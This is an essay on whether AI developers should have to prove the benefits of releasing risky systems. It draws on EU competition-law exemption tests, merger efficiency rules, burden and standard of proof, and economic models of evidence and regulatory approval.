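# Should AI developers have to prove the benefits of a risky deployment? Lessons from exemption tests

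## The question and the four-part exemption test

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a risky capability, meaning an ability that could cause serious harm if someone misuses it or the system fails. For example, a model that helps biologists design vaccines might also help an amateur make a virus more dangerous. A developer who wants to release such a model will usually argue that it does good, and may well be right. The questions are who has to prove that benefit and which people it has to reach.

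Competition law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Firms that agree not to compete can raise prices and leave buyers with less choice, so the law forbids many such agreements. But some of those agreements also lead to cheaper or better goods. European Union (EU) law handles this conflict with an exemption test, a rule that permits otherwise forbidden conduct if the party proves stated benefits and meets stated limits. The test is much stricter than weighing benefits against harms, and how much of it could work for AI depends on the details.

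### The ban and its four conditions

Both the ban and the exemption are in Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Article 101(1) bans agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Price fixing, limits on production and the sharing out of markets are among its examples. Under Article 101(2) a banned agreement is automatically void. Article 101(3) then allows an exemption for agreements that meet four conditions, in this order:

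1. The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get "a fair share of the resulting benefit".
3. The agreement puts no restriction on the firms that is "not indispensable" to those aims.
4. The firms do not gain the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Competition lawyers call the gain in the opening condition an efficiency. It can be a lower cost, better quality or a new product.

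The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) give the fullest official account of how the conditions work. The Commission is the EU's executive and main competition authority, and Article 81 is the old number of Article 101. The conditions are cumulative, so an agreement that fails one loses the exemption however well it does on the rest. They are also exhaustive, meaning that an authority cannot add a fifth condition when all four are met.

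In principle, any agreement can qualify for the exemption. The competition lawyer David Bailey points out in *Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003* (2016) that EU law has no category of conduct that is illegal "per se", meaning with no defence available. Even a price-fixing cartel may plead the exemption, but the European Commission expects it to fail at least the benefit and fair-share conditions, and Bailey notes that the defence has failed in virtually every case.

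### Two tyre makers

The European Commission uses two tyre examples to illustrate two of the test's four conditions, benefit and fair share. In the first, two firms set up a joint venture to develop a tyre with many separate cells, so that a puncture in one cell does not collapse the tyre and the driver does not need a spare. In the second, an agreement lets two tyre makers sell a much safer tyre three years early but gives them enough extra market power to raise prices by 5%. Combined into one case, with a few invented details, the examples can illustrate all four conditions.

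The first part of the test is that the agreement must produce a benefit. Greater safety and no longer needing a spare wheel both count because they are objective gains, not just gains in the eyes of A and B. The firms have to substantiate what the gain is, how the agreement produces it, how likely and how large it is, and how and when it will be achieved. Savings that come merely from using market power do not count. If A and B agreed to make fewer tyres, for example, their costs would fall, but they would create nothing of value. The link between the agreement and the gain must also normally be direct. The European Commission generally considers the link too uncertain and remote when firms argue that an agreement will raise their profits and that the profits will pay for research.

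The next condition is indispensability, which means that the benefit cannot be had by a less harmful route. The Treaty lists it after fair share, but the European Commission considers it first, because a restriction that the firms did not need is unlawful anyway and its effects on consumers need not be weighed. A and B must show that they reasonably needed both the joint venture and each restriction inside it. Suppose A owns the cell design and B has the moulding process. A could license the design to B, and the two would go on making tyres separately. If the tyre works only when both engineering teams keep adjusting design and process together, a licence would probably not be enough. The Commission reasons in much the same way about two manufacturers that pool their plants and key staff to cut production costs by a further 5%. If the contract also fixes the prices of the ordinary tyres A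 and B already sell, that clause is void, because they do not need it to develop a new tyre. The rest of the agreement can survive if it makes sense without the clause.

The European Commission takes "fair share" to mean that the consumers affected by the restriction must, as a group, end up no worse off, not that they must receive a set percentage of the gains. Meeting this condition therefore depends on pass-on, the part of the firms' saving or gain that reaches their customers. In the tyre case, buyers pay 5% more and get a safer tyre three years early. After those three years they would have had the tyre anyway, but the higher price may remain.

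Suppose, using invented figures, that a tyre costs €100, the agreement adds €5, and buyers value the extra safety at €20. They gain €15 a tyre for three years, then lose €5 a tyre for as long as the higher price lasts. With steady sales and no discounting of later years, nine years of that loss would cancel the three years of gain. In its own example, the Commission thought that early access to the safer tyre would probably outweigh the price rise. On these figures it would, unless A and B kept their market power for a very long time.

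The last condition is that the agreement must not end competition. It passes if several other tyre makers sell good products and run their own research. If A and B are the only two firms developing new tyres, the agreement ends competition in innovation and therefore fails, even if every driver would be better off next year. The European Commission puts protecting rivalry ahead of efficiencies because it considers the longer-term losses from ending competition greater than the short-term gains.

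### The shorter test for mergers

Merging firms can also claim efficiencies, under a three-part EU test. The European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines require efficiencies to benefit consumers, be merger-specific and be verifiable, and again all the conditions must hold. As in the tyre case, consumers must not be worse off as a result of the merger. Merger-specificity is the same idea as indispensability, so the firms must show that they could not get similar gains by a less anticompetitive route such as a licence or a joint venture. Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* explains that efficiencies are verifiable when the Commission can be reasonably certain that they are likely to occur and will be large enough to counteract the harm.

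The two tests overlap more than one would expect from the number of conditions in each. Firms defending an agreement must also make their claims verifiable, as part of proving the benefit. The merger test has no separate condition on eliminating competition, but the Commission demands more convincing efficiencies as the likely harm grows.

A bigger difference is when the question comes up. Until May 2004, firms notified their agreements to the Commission and asked for authorization. Since then, as Bailey describes, they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and they may have to defend that judgment later. Merging firms, by contrast, notify the Commission and make their claims during its review. An approval system for AI releases would be more like merger control, because developers would argue for the benefits before anyone knew whether those benefits would appear.

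On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to mergers that firms notify after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They give more detailed guidance on efficiencies, including gains from innovation and investment that take longer to reach consumers. The April 2026 draft kept the three conditions, as the law firm White & Case noted in *The European Commission’s new draft Merger Guidelines*.

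### What it means to prove a benefit

In the law of evidence, the burden of proof, the evidential burden and the standard of proof are easy to confuse. For example, a landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The landlord has the burden of proof, which is the duty to establish the point, so if nobody can tell at the end who caused the stain, the tenant gets the money back. The landlord produces photographs showing that the carpet was clean when the tenant moved in and stained when the tenant left. The tenant now has an evidential burden, which is the duty to bring enough evidence to make the other side answer. The tenant finds an old message reporting a leaking radiator above the stain, and the evidential burden returns to the landlord. It can move between them many times, but the burden of proof stays with the landlord. The standard of proof is how convincing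 the evidence has to be. If it is "more likely than not", the landlord only has to show that the tenant is slightly more likely than not to have caused the stain.

In an Article 101 case, someone must first prove that the agreement restricts competition. The exemption matters only after that, and the firms relying on it must prove that all four conditions are met. According to the European Commission, an agreement that doesn't restrict competition needs no benefits to justify it.

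The same sequence separates proof of safety from proof of benefit in AI. A developer proves safety by showing that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, and proves benefit by showing what people gain from it and how much. Neither proof establishes the other, since a harmless chatbot may be useless and a model that speeds up drug discovery may be dangerous. Under a rule modelled on Article 101, a developer who showed that the risky capability was absent would never have to discuss benefits. A developer who could not show this would have to prove a benefit, even with evidence that the safeguards usually work.

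Competition law also offers some evidence on how claims of benefit fare, provided we distinguish two measures. The acceptance rate is the share of claimed benefits that an authority accepts when it decides. The realization rate is the share of a claimed benefit that is later found to have been achieved. If firms make ten claims and the authority accepts two, the acceptance rate is 20%. If one of those claims was for savings of €10 million a year and auditors later find €6 million, the realization rate for that claim is 60%. A low acceptance rate may mean that firms exaggerate, or that the authority is too hard to convince. Finding out which requires measuring what happened afterwards.

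### From agreements to AI releases

Each condition has a rough counterpart for a developer who wants to release a system with a risky capability. The affected parties in the table are the people the deployment puts at risk, whether or not they use the system.

| Condition in Article 101(3) | What firms must show | What an AI developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An objective gain that the agreement directly causes | A specific gain that the release directly causes, such as faster vaccine design |
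| Fair share | Consumers end up no worse off | The affected parties end up no worse off |
| Indispensability | No realistic, less restrictive route gives the same gain | No realistic, less risky route, such as access for vetted laboratories only, gives the same gain |
| No elimination of competition | Enough rivalry survives | The risk stays under a ceiling that no benefit can raise |

Some of this carries over easily to AI. A developer might argue that revenue from a risky release will pay for safety research. This resembles the claim that higher profits will pay for research and development, and it would face the same objection that the benefit is too remote. The bottom row carries over least well. Competition law protects rivalry, so efficiencies cannot justify eliminating all the rivalry in a market. A rule for AI would protect people from serious harm, and the nearest equivalent is a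 level of risk that developers may not exceed, whatever benefits they offer. Article 101 does not help determine that level.

The analogy also has three weaknesses. One is that AI can cause a different kind of harm. When tyre buyers pay too much, a better tyre can make up for it, and the European Commission can compare the two at least roughly in money. Harm from AI may be physical, and better software does not compensate someone who has died. It may also be permanent. The Commission judges agreements that firms cannot undo, such as a decision to abandon two separate research projects and pool the work, only on the facts at the time the firms carried them out. If rival projects that made the agreement acceptable later fail, the agreement remains lawful. That is fair to the firms, and the public can probably tolerate the consequences. The same rule would be much harder to accept for a model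 whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download and keep, if researchers found a year later that it was far more dangerous than the evidence had suggested.

The two settings also differ in who is harmed. The European Commission defines "consumers" as the firms' direct and indirect customers, including other businesses that buy the product, so the people who pay the higher price are broadly the people who get the better tyre. The Commission normally refuses to offset a loss to consumers in one market with a gain to consumers in an unrelated one. With AI, the people harmed may usually not be the ones who benefit. Someone who falls ill because a stranger misused a biology model may never have bought anything from its developer. The table therefore replaces the Treaty's "consumers" with "affected parties". This makes fair share much harder to prove, because a developer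 can show that its customers are satisfied far more easily than it can show benefits for everyone at risk.

An exemption test requires a prohibition. Firms accept the burden of proving benefits because their agreement is void without the exemption. In most places, the law does not require developers to prove a benefit before releasing an AI system, so they have no prohibition to be exempted from. Legislators who wanted an exemption test for AI would first have to write the prohibition and specify which capabilities are risky enough to trigger it.

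## Who has to prove the benefit

Legislators who write a prohibition also have to decide who loses when the evidence about benefits is inconclusive. In EU competition law, the accuser has to prove that an agreement restricts competition, and the firms have to prove that it qualifies for an exemption. This rule is in Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), the main EU law on enforcing the competition rules. National courts apply the same rule, so a customer who sues over an agreement starts with the same burden of proof as the European Commission would.

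### How the burden works in a case

To prove that an agreement restricts competition, an authority doesn't have to show any effect on the market if the agreement is harmful enough by nature, as price-fixing cartels are. For other agreements, it has to compare what happened with how firms would have competed without the agreement.

If the authority succeeds, the firms must then prove the benefit. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C 333 21 European Superleague Company* (2023) concerned FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, whose rules barred new club competitions without their approval. The Court accepted that such rules might have good aims, including keeping the sport open and sharing money within it. But FIFA and UEFA had to prove to the national court that pursuing these aims led to "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" that made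 up for the harm to competition. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to prove the benefits of a deployment rather than rely on a mission statement about curing disease.

Firms that do bring evidence can put pressure on the authority, as happened in a dispute over Spanish medicine prices. Spain capped prices below those in the United Kingdom, so wholesalers could profit by buying medicines in Spain and reselling them in Britain. In 1998 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline introduced sales conditions that made Spanish wholesalers pay more for medicines meant for other EU countries. It asked the European Commission for an exemption, arguing that the extra income would help pay for new drugs. The Commission refused in 2001, saying that GlaxoSmithKline had not proved its case.

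The Court of First Instance (2006), then the EU's lower court, annulled the refusal. It agreed that the sales conditions restricted competition, but found that the Commission had not properly examined the company's arguments and economic evidence about innovation. On appeal, the European Court of Justice (2009) upheld that finding. Chillin'Competition's *Tougher Article 81(1) EC, Laxer Article 81(3) EC* (2009) quotes a passage in which the Court confirmed that the company has the burden of proof, but added that the company's facts may oblige the other side "to provide an explanation or justification". If the other side gives none, a court may conclude that the company has proved its point.

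The evidential burden had passed back to the Commission, while the burden of proof stayed with GlaxoSmithKline. The company did not win an exemption. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *ECJ confirms that GSK distribution arrangements must be reassessed by Commission* (2009) explains that the Commission had to look again at whether the effect on investment in innovation might justify the agreement.

A developer who argues that revenue from a risky release will pay for safety research makes much the same claim as GlaxoSmithKline did. The link may still be too remote, but under the GlaxoSmithKline rule a regulator could not dismiss the claim on principle if the developer offered serious evidence for it.

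### Where the split becomes unclear

The legal scholar Andriani Kalintiri argues in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU* (2015) that this division is less clear than it looks. One reason is that courts already consider benefits when they decide whether an agreement restricts competition. For example, someone who sells a business may promise not to compete with the buyer. Without that promise, the seller could win back the customers the buyer had paid for. Courts have held that such restrictions can fall outside the ban. The benefit then counts at the stage where the authority has the burden of proof, and the firms don't have to prove the four conditions.

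Kalintiri also argues that harm and benefit both bear on a single question, whether the agreement is harmful overall. If the evidence doesn't settle that question, the firms get the benefit of the doubt on the restriction but lose on the exemption. She finds this hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, which EU courts apply in competition cases because the fines can be large. It is even harder if, as she believes, firms in practice have to match the high standard of proof that the Commission has already met. She also worries that the Commission will define restrictions broadly if the firms have to prove the benefits.

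She proposes giving firms only an evidential burden. They would have to produce whatever evidence of benefits they had, and the Commission would have to prove that the agreement was harmful on balance. If the evidence about a benefit were evenly matched, the firms would win, whereas today they lose. The European Court of Justice has not moved in this direction, and it kept the existing split in the football case.

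The presumption of innocence matters less when a developer asks for permission before a release, because nobody has accused the developer of anything and a refusal is not a fine. But the overlap between restriction and benefit would also be a problem for AI. If a regulator considers a biology model's medical uses when deciding whether the model's abilities count as a risky capability, the developer gets credit for benefits it has not proved. Legislators could avoid this by defining risky capabilities only by the harm they could cause and considering benefits only in the exemption test.

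### Merger cases in the United States

American courts use something closer to Kalintiri's arrangement. The leading case is *U.S. v. Baker Hughes Inc* (1990), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Baker Hughes Inc*, a firm called Tampella wanted to buy a rival maker of underground drilling rigs from Baker Hughes. The government's case against the purchase relied mainly on figures showing that the American market for the rigs was small and highly concentrated.

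The government lost the case. Under the court's approach, such figures create a presumption that the merger will harm competition. The firms then have an evidential burden, which they can meet by showing that the figures are misleading. If they do, the government has to produce more evidence, and the burden of proof stays with the government throughout.

The drilling-rig makers argued mostly about market conditions and the chance of new rivals, not about efficiencies. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp describes a similar order of proof for efficiencies under the government's merger guidelines. If the government shows that a merger will probably raise prices by 3%, the firms have to show savings that would cancel the whole increase. The Supreme Court has never approved a separate efficiency defence, and has treated efficiencies as part of the question of whether the merger does harm.

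Firms therefore have to produce much the same evidence under US and EU law. But if the court is still undecided at the end, it should rule for the firms under *Baker Hughes* and against them under Article 101(3). The European rule looks safer for a risky AI system, at least if the developer plans to publish the weights, because a regulator can later approve a release it refused but can't recall published weights.

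### What silence tells a regulator

The most common economic argument for putting the burden of proof on the applicant is that the applicant knows more about the benefit and can prove it more easily. Hovenkamp notes that estimating a merger's savings means looking inside a firm, while estimating its harm means understanding a whole market. An AI developer likewise has the test results, usage logs and customer contracts, which a regulator would have to request or try to reproduce. Kalintiri accepts that whoever has the evidence should produce it, which competition lawyers call "proof proximity". But this only justifies an evidential burden, meaning a duty to produce evidence, and doesn't explain why the applicant should lose if the evidence is still unclear.

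The economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) suggests a further reason, which is that silence can be informative. Suppose three firms sell products worth 0, 50 and 100 to buyers. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, but each firm can prove its product's value at no cost and cannot fake the proof. If all three say nothing, buyers will pay the average, 50. The firm with the best product can get more by proving that its product is worth 100. Buyers then know that a silent firm's product is worth either 0 or 50, so they offer 25. The middle firm now gains by proving its product's value too. Only the firm with the worthless product stays silent, so buyers can infer that its product is worth 0.

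A permission works differently from a price because the regulator can only grant or refuse it. Suppose the three products are AI systems and each release would cause expected harm of 40. If the regulator assumes that silent firms' systems have the average benefit of 50, it approves all three, because 50 exceeds 40. The best firm then gains nothing by proving that its benefit is higher, so the process that Milgrom described never starts. If the regulator refuses every silent firm, the two firms with useful systems prove their benefits, and the third is refused because its system has none. The total benefit is 150 either way, but the total expected harm falls from 120 to 80.

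### When the applicant has to pay for the evidence

The firms in Milgrom's model already know what their products are worth, but many AI developers would have to pay for studies without knowing how they would turn out. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani analyse this problem in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), which they apply mainly to drug approval. In their model, an applicant pays for research a little at a time and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains by approving a good product and loses by approving a bad one. Both see the results as they arrive and update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The applicant continues until the estimate reaches the level the regulator requires for approval or falls so low that more research isn't worth the money.

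An invented example shows why the applicant's right to give up matters. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 AI systems are good, so each system starts with an estimated 30% chance of being good. The regulator approves a system if the estimate reaches 60%, and the applicant gives up if it falls to 10%. If the starting estimate is sound, new evidence is as likely to change it in one direction as the other, once the size of each change is taken into account, so the final estimates must average 30%. If *P* is the chance of approval, then 0.6*P* + 0.1(1 − *P*) = 0.3, which makes *P* 0.4. The regulator therefore approves 40 of the 100 systems, and 24 of those (60%) are good.

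| Regulator approves at | Applicant gives up at | Good systems approved (of 30) | Bad systems approved (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 24 | 16 |
| 80% | 10% | 23 | 6 |
| 80% | 20% | 13 | 3 |

If applicants stay as persistent as before, raising the bar to 80% stops ten bad systems and only one good one. But a higher bar also makes research longer and success less likely, so applicants will tend to give up sooner. If they give up at 20%, more than half of the good systems never reach the public because their developers stopped paying for studies, even though nobody has shown that those systems are bad.

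The outcome also depends on who controls the process. If the applicant decides when to stop and the regulator can only say yes or no, the applicant will stop as soon as the evidence is just enough for the regulator to prefer approval. On average, the regulator gains nothing from these approvals. It does better if it can commit in advance to a standard of evidence. Otherwise, it will be tempted to ask for one more study, since the applicant pays, and applicants who expect this will give up early. A regulator may therefore get more useful research by promising to accept less evidence than it would later like to have. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does best by leaving control with the applicant.

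### Problems with burdening the applicant

In Henry and Ottaviani's basic model, the regulator sees every result, but real applicants have good reasons to hide some. Suppose a good AI system passes a trial 80% of the time and a useless one passes 10% of the time. If the developer runs the trial once, a pass raises the regulator's estimate of the chance that the system is good from 30% to 77%. If the developer can secretly run it up to ten times and report only a success, a useless system has a 65% chance of passing at least once, so a reported pass raises the estimate to only about 40%. This also hurts honest developers, because the regulator cannot tell whether a reported pass came from the first attempt or the tenth.

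Drug companies' antidepressant trials show how much selective reporting can distort the evidence. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues checked how medical journals had reported 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. The FDA saw much more of the evidence than doctors did because the companies had to register their trials and submit the results. An AI regulator would need the same rule, with developers registering each study of benefits before they start it.

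Making applicants prove the benefit would also favour the largest developers, which is awkward for a rule borrowed from competition law. A large developer that expects €200 million in profit will readily pay €10 million for a study. A university laboratory may have a diagnostic system that is worth €50 million to patients but would earn the laboratory only €2 million. The laboratory will not pay for the study, and the regulator will be unable to distinguish it from a firm with a useless product. Public money for studies would help, as would letting several small applicants share one.

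The developer doesn't always have the best evidence, either. It can count the biologists who use its model, but hospitals and health agencies are more likely to know whether patients got a vaccine sooner. Kalintiri complains that the present split of the burden of proof lets the Commission ignore signs of a benefit that come from third parties. The Commission can seek out this evidence instead, because the Council of the European Union gave it the power to demand information from firms in general, not only from those it suspects. An AI regulator with a similar power could collect evidence from third parties and still leave the burden of proof with the developer.

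Regulators' incentives may be the hardest problem to fix. Everyone will know who approved a system that causes a disaster, but patients will probably never find out that a refusal delayed a treatment that would have helped them. A regulator that wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for too much evidence, and the burden of proof makes this easy, because the regulator can always say that the applicant has not proved enough. GlaxoSmithKline asked for its exemption in 1998, and in 2009 the courts were still telling the Commission to consider the request properly. Legislators could set a deadline to prevent such delays, but they would also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would in effect move the burden to the regulator, especially in complicated cases, while automatic refusal would give a cautious regulator a reason to do nothing.

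## How strong the proof has to be

If a regulator can always ask for one more study, developers need a standard of proof so they know when they have proved enough. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if wrongly permitting a deployment does as much damage as wrongly blocking one.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a deployment is net beneficial, meaning that it does more good than harm. Let *L*₁ be the loss from permitting a harmful deployment and *L*₂ the loss from blocking a good one. If the regulator permits the deployment, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*₁. If it refuses, the expected loss is *pL*₂. Permission is the better choice when the expected loss from it is smaller, which happens when

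*p* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

Suppose that permitting a harmful biology model and blocking a good one would each cost €10 million. The threshold is then 10/20, or 0.5, which is the "more likely than not" standard. If permitting a harmful model would instead cost €90 million, the threshold rises to 90/100, or 0.9. If the regulator thinks the model is 80% likely to be net beneficial, permission has an expected loss of €18 million and refusal one of €8 million, so it should refuse the model even though the model is probably good. At 95%, the expected losses are €4.5 million and €9.5 million, so it should permit the model.

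The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, but people will disagree about that ratio. Officials who fear blame may also use the wrong ratio. If the public would lose equally from either mistake but officials expect nine times as much blame for a wrongful approval, they will act as if the threshold were 90%. Legislators can limit this by setting the standard themselves. For the worst harms, the formula stops being practical. If a wrongful approval would be 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 99.9%, and it is hard to imagine a study that could justify so much confidence. This is a reason to have a fixed ceiling on risk as well.

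The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a standard of proof should also account for how people respond to it. He writes mainly about liability for past acts. If courts make liability easy to prove, they deter harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless acts that might look harmful. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects, and it can be far from "more likely than not".

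The formula fits permits better than lawsuits, because a permit is a decision about the future. But the standard will also affect which developers apply. If a strict standard keeps away most developers with bad systems, the average application will be better, and the regulator can be more confident in an application with the same evidence. If it mostly keeps away small laboratories that cannot afford the studies, the public will lose more than the formula implies.

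### When it is better to wait

The formula treats a refusal as final, but a regulator can often refuse now and permit the system later. This option matters most when the harm is irreversible and new evidence is still arriving. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. They showed that keeping the area has an extra value, because the owner can still develop it after learning more but cannot undo development.

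Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. The release would bring a net benefit of 100 if the model is good and a net loss of 300 if it is harmful, so the threshold for permitting it is a 300/400, or 75%, probability that the model is good. The regulator puts that probability at 80%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so under the formula the regulator should permit it.

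But suppose a study will show within a year whether the model is good, and a year's delay would reduce the benefit of a good model from 100 to 90. If the regulator waits and permits the model only if it is good, the expected value is 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is much better than publishing now. Even if the study would detect only half of harmful models, waiting would be worth 42.

The threshold for immediate release also changes. Refusing a good model now means losing only the 10 from delay, rather than its whole benefit, so the threshold becomes 300/(300 + 10), or about 97%.

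Suppose instead that the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers. If the model is harmful, the regulator can order the developer to switch it off after a year, which limits the loss to 30. The threshold for immediate release is then 30/(30 + 10), or 75% again, and permission is slightly better than waiting. The same evidence about the same model can therefore justify permitting hosted access but not the release of its weights.

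None of this justifies endless delay. Waiting is useful only if the new evidence could change the decision, and some evidence appears only when people use a system. Delay can also do permanent harm. If a good diagnostic system would have saved a thousand patients during the year of waiting, their deaths count as harm from the delay.

### Several conditions at once

So far the regulator has had to decide only whether the deployment is net beneficial. An exemption test has several conditions, and the applicant must meet all of them. Suppose a developer must prove that its model speeds up vaccine design, that the affected parties get enough of the benefit, and that no less risky release would do the same. The regulator thinks each claim is 70% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

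| Number of independent conditions | Chance that all hold if each is 70% likely | Needed for each to reach 50% overall | Needed for each to reach 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| 4 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

A standard that applies to the whole case therefore becomes much harder to meet as legislators add conditions. If the standard applies to each condition separately, the developer in the example meets a "more likely than not" standard on all three conditions, even though there is a 66% chance that at least one of its claims is false.

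Courts do not normally multiply probabilities in this way. American judges usually tell jurors to decide whether a party has proved each part of its case, not to work out the probability that all the parts are true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed this puzzle in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), and legal scholars now call it the conjunction problem.

There are some good reasons for this. Judges and jurors rarely have numbers to multiply, and the conditions in a real case are seldom independent. For example, a trial showing that hospitals using a model treat patients sooner supports both the claim that there is a benefit and the claim that patients receive it. Suppose the benefit is 70% likely, and each of the two remaining conditions is 90% likely to hold, given that the earlier ones do. The probability of all three is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%.

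Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead, in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), that people who decide cases compare whole explanations and choose the more plausible one. Both sides' explanations have several parts, so it would be unfair to multiply the probabilities of the parts for only one side.

Before approving a risky system, a regulator still needs to know how likely the whole case is to be true. It could use the separate conditions to reject applications with an obvious gap, and then ask whether the probability of a net benefit is above the threshold. This would stop a developer from getting approval with several claims that are each only just convincing. Legislators would have to say explicitly that the threshold applies to the net benefit, because a court might otherwise apply it to each condition.

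### How EU merger law set its standard

EU merger law has had to address both how high the standard of proof should be and what it applies to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the Assessment of Horizontal Mergers Under the EC Council Regulation* (2004) did not specify what probability would make the Commission "reasonably certain" of an efficiency. Under the guidelines, the greater the possible harm to competition, the surer the Commission had to be that the efficiencies were substantial, likely and going to reach consumers. Efficiencies were "highly unlikely" to justify approving a merger that came close to creating a monopoly.

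The sliding scale roughly follows from the formula, because a larger possible harm increases *L*₁ and so raises the threshold. But the scale combines two requirements that should be kept separate. A merger that will raise prices by 10% needs larger savings than one that will raise them by 1%, even if everyone is certain about both figures. The savings may also need to be more certain, because a mistake would cost consumers more.

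The European Court of Justice settled the standard of proof for mergers in *Commission v CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P) in July 2023. The owner of the mobile network Three wanted to buy its rival O2, which would have left the United Kingdom with three mobile network operators instead of four. The European Commission blocked the purchase in 2016. In 2020 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm.

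The Court of Justice rejected this standard. The Commission only has to show that significant harm to competition is "more likely than not", using a sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence. ERT (2026), a group of leaders of large European companies, explains that the Court relied on the symmetry of the EU's merger regulation, which does not set a higher standard for prohibiting a merger than for clearing one. The Court also reasoned that merger review involves predicting the future, which often makes strong proof impossible. It did not compare how bad the two possible mistakes are, but under the formula a threshold of 50% is right only if wrongly prohibiting a merger is as bad as wrongly clearing one.

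Merging firms still have to prove efficiencies after the judgment. The General Court had thought that every merger would produce savings, and it criticised the Commission for leaving them out of its analysis. The Court of Justice disagreed, so firms cannot rely on a presumption that their merger will save money.

In April 2026 the European Commission published a draft of its new *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026). Under the draft, firms would present a "theory of benefit", an account of how the merger would benefit consumers, to match the Commission's theory of harm. Their evidence would have to meet the same standard that the Commission must meet for harm. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* (2026) describes this as applying "more likely than not" to benefits as well as harms, and calls it a significant departure from past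 practice.

The draft's own wording is a little narrower. It applies "more likely than not" to the overall conclusion about the merger, and a footnote excludes the individual facts and steps behind it. The draft also keeps the sliding scale, so firms would need more certain efficiencies when the harm is more certain. Elsewhere it requires benefits to offset the harm with "an equivalent degree of likelihood over time". An efficiency that is 55% likely might therefore not be enough against a price rise that is 95% likely, even though both are more likely than not.

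The 7 December announcement of the final guidelines, as EUbusiness reported it, does not mention the standard of proof. The draft was explicitly preliminary, so its wording on this point may have changed.

### Whether benefits should be as easy to prove as harms

Some competition lawyers think the equality in the draft was incomplete. Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* points out that firms must prove each of the three efficiency conditions separately, and that an efficiency is disregarded if it narrowly fails any one of them. The Commission, by contrast, can prove harm from the evidence as a whole. For instance, it may rely on evidence that two merging firms compete fairly closely without proving that they are each other's closest rivals. It also doesn't have to quantify the harm in every case, whereas firms should quantify their efficiencies where they reasonably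 can. Wolters Kluwer adds that the draft was in some respects more restrictive than the guidelines it was meant to replace.

Part of this difference comes from logic rather than unfair treatment. Evidence that two firms compete closely is a sign of harm, and several weak signs can add up to a strong case. The efficiency conditions, by contrast, must all be met. If there is a 45% chance that customers will receive any of a saving, the chance that the saving benefits them cannot be higher than 45%, however good the evidence on the other conditions.

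The critics have a better case against ignoring a benefit that narrowly fails the standard of proof. Suppose a merger has a 60% chance of costing consumers €50 million and a 45% chance of bringing them €100 million. The expected harm is €30 million and the expected benefit is €45 million. An authority that counts only effects that are more likely than not will count the harm in full, ignore the benefit and block the merger. It would do better to weight both by their probability. The same would be true for AI, where some of the largest claimed benefits, such as a cure for a disease, may be unlikely. But a developer could then justify almost any release by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, so the regulator would need evidence for the probability as well as the size.

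ERT also complains that the Commission treats long-term predictions differently depending on who makes them. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged, the Commission considered reduced innovation a central part of the harm and required them to sell research assets. ERT argues that if a predicted loss of innovation can count against a merger, a predicted gain should be able to count in its favour. This seems right as a rule about what evidence to admit, but it doesn't follow that the two predictions are equally believable.

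Evidence of benefits may be less believable than evidence of harm. Network Law Review's *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* argues for making good mergers easier to defend, but acknowledges that benefits from innovation and investment are "inherently harder to quantify ex ante and easier to construct post hoc". Others can see when a firm cuts a research programme, but a firm promising a new product can describe whatever product would be most persuasive.

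Experience with past mergers may also justify scepticism. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) say that mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher markups (the gap between price and cost). BEUC campaigns for stricter merger control, and an average is weak evidence about any particular merger. Still, if most promises of innovation fail, an authority should start by assuming that the next one will probably fail too.

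A sceptical starting point means that a firm has to bring stronger evidence, even though the standard of proof stays the same. Suppose that only 20% of similar claims have turned out to be true. To reach a 50% threshold, the firm needs evidence that would be four times as likely to appear if its claim were true as if it were false. If half of similar claims had been true, the firm would start at 50%, and any evidence in its favour would be enough.

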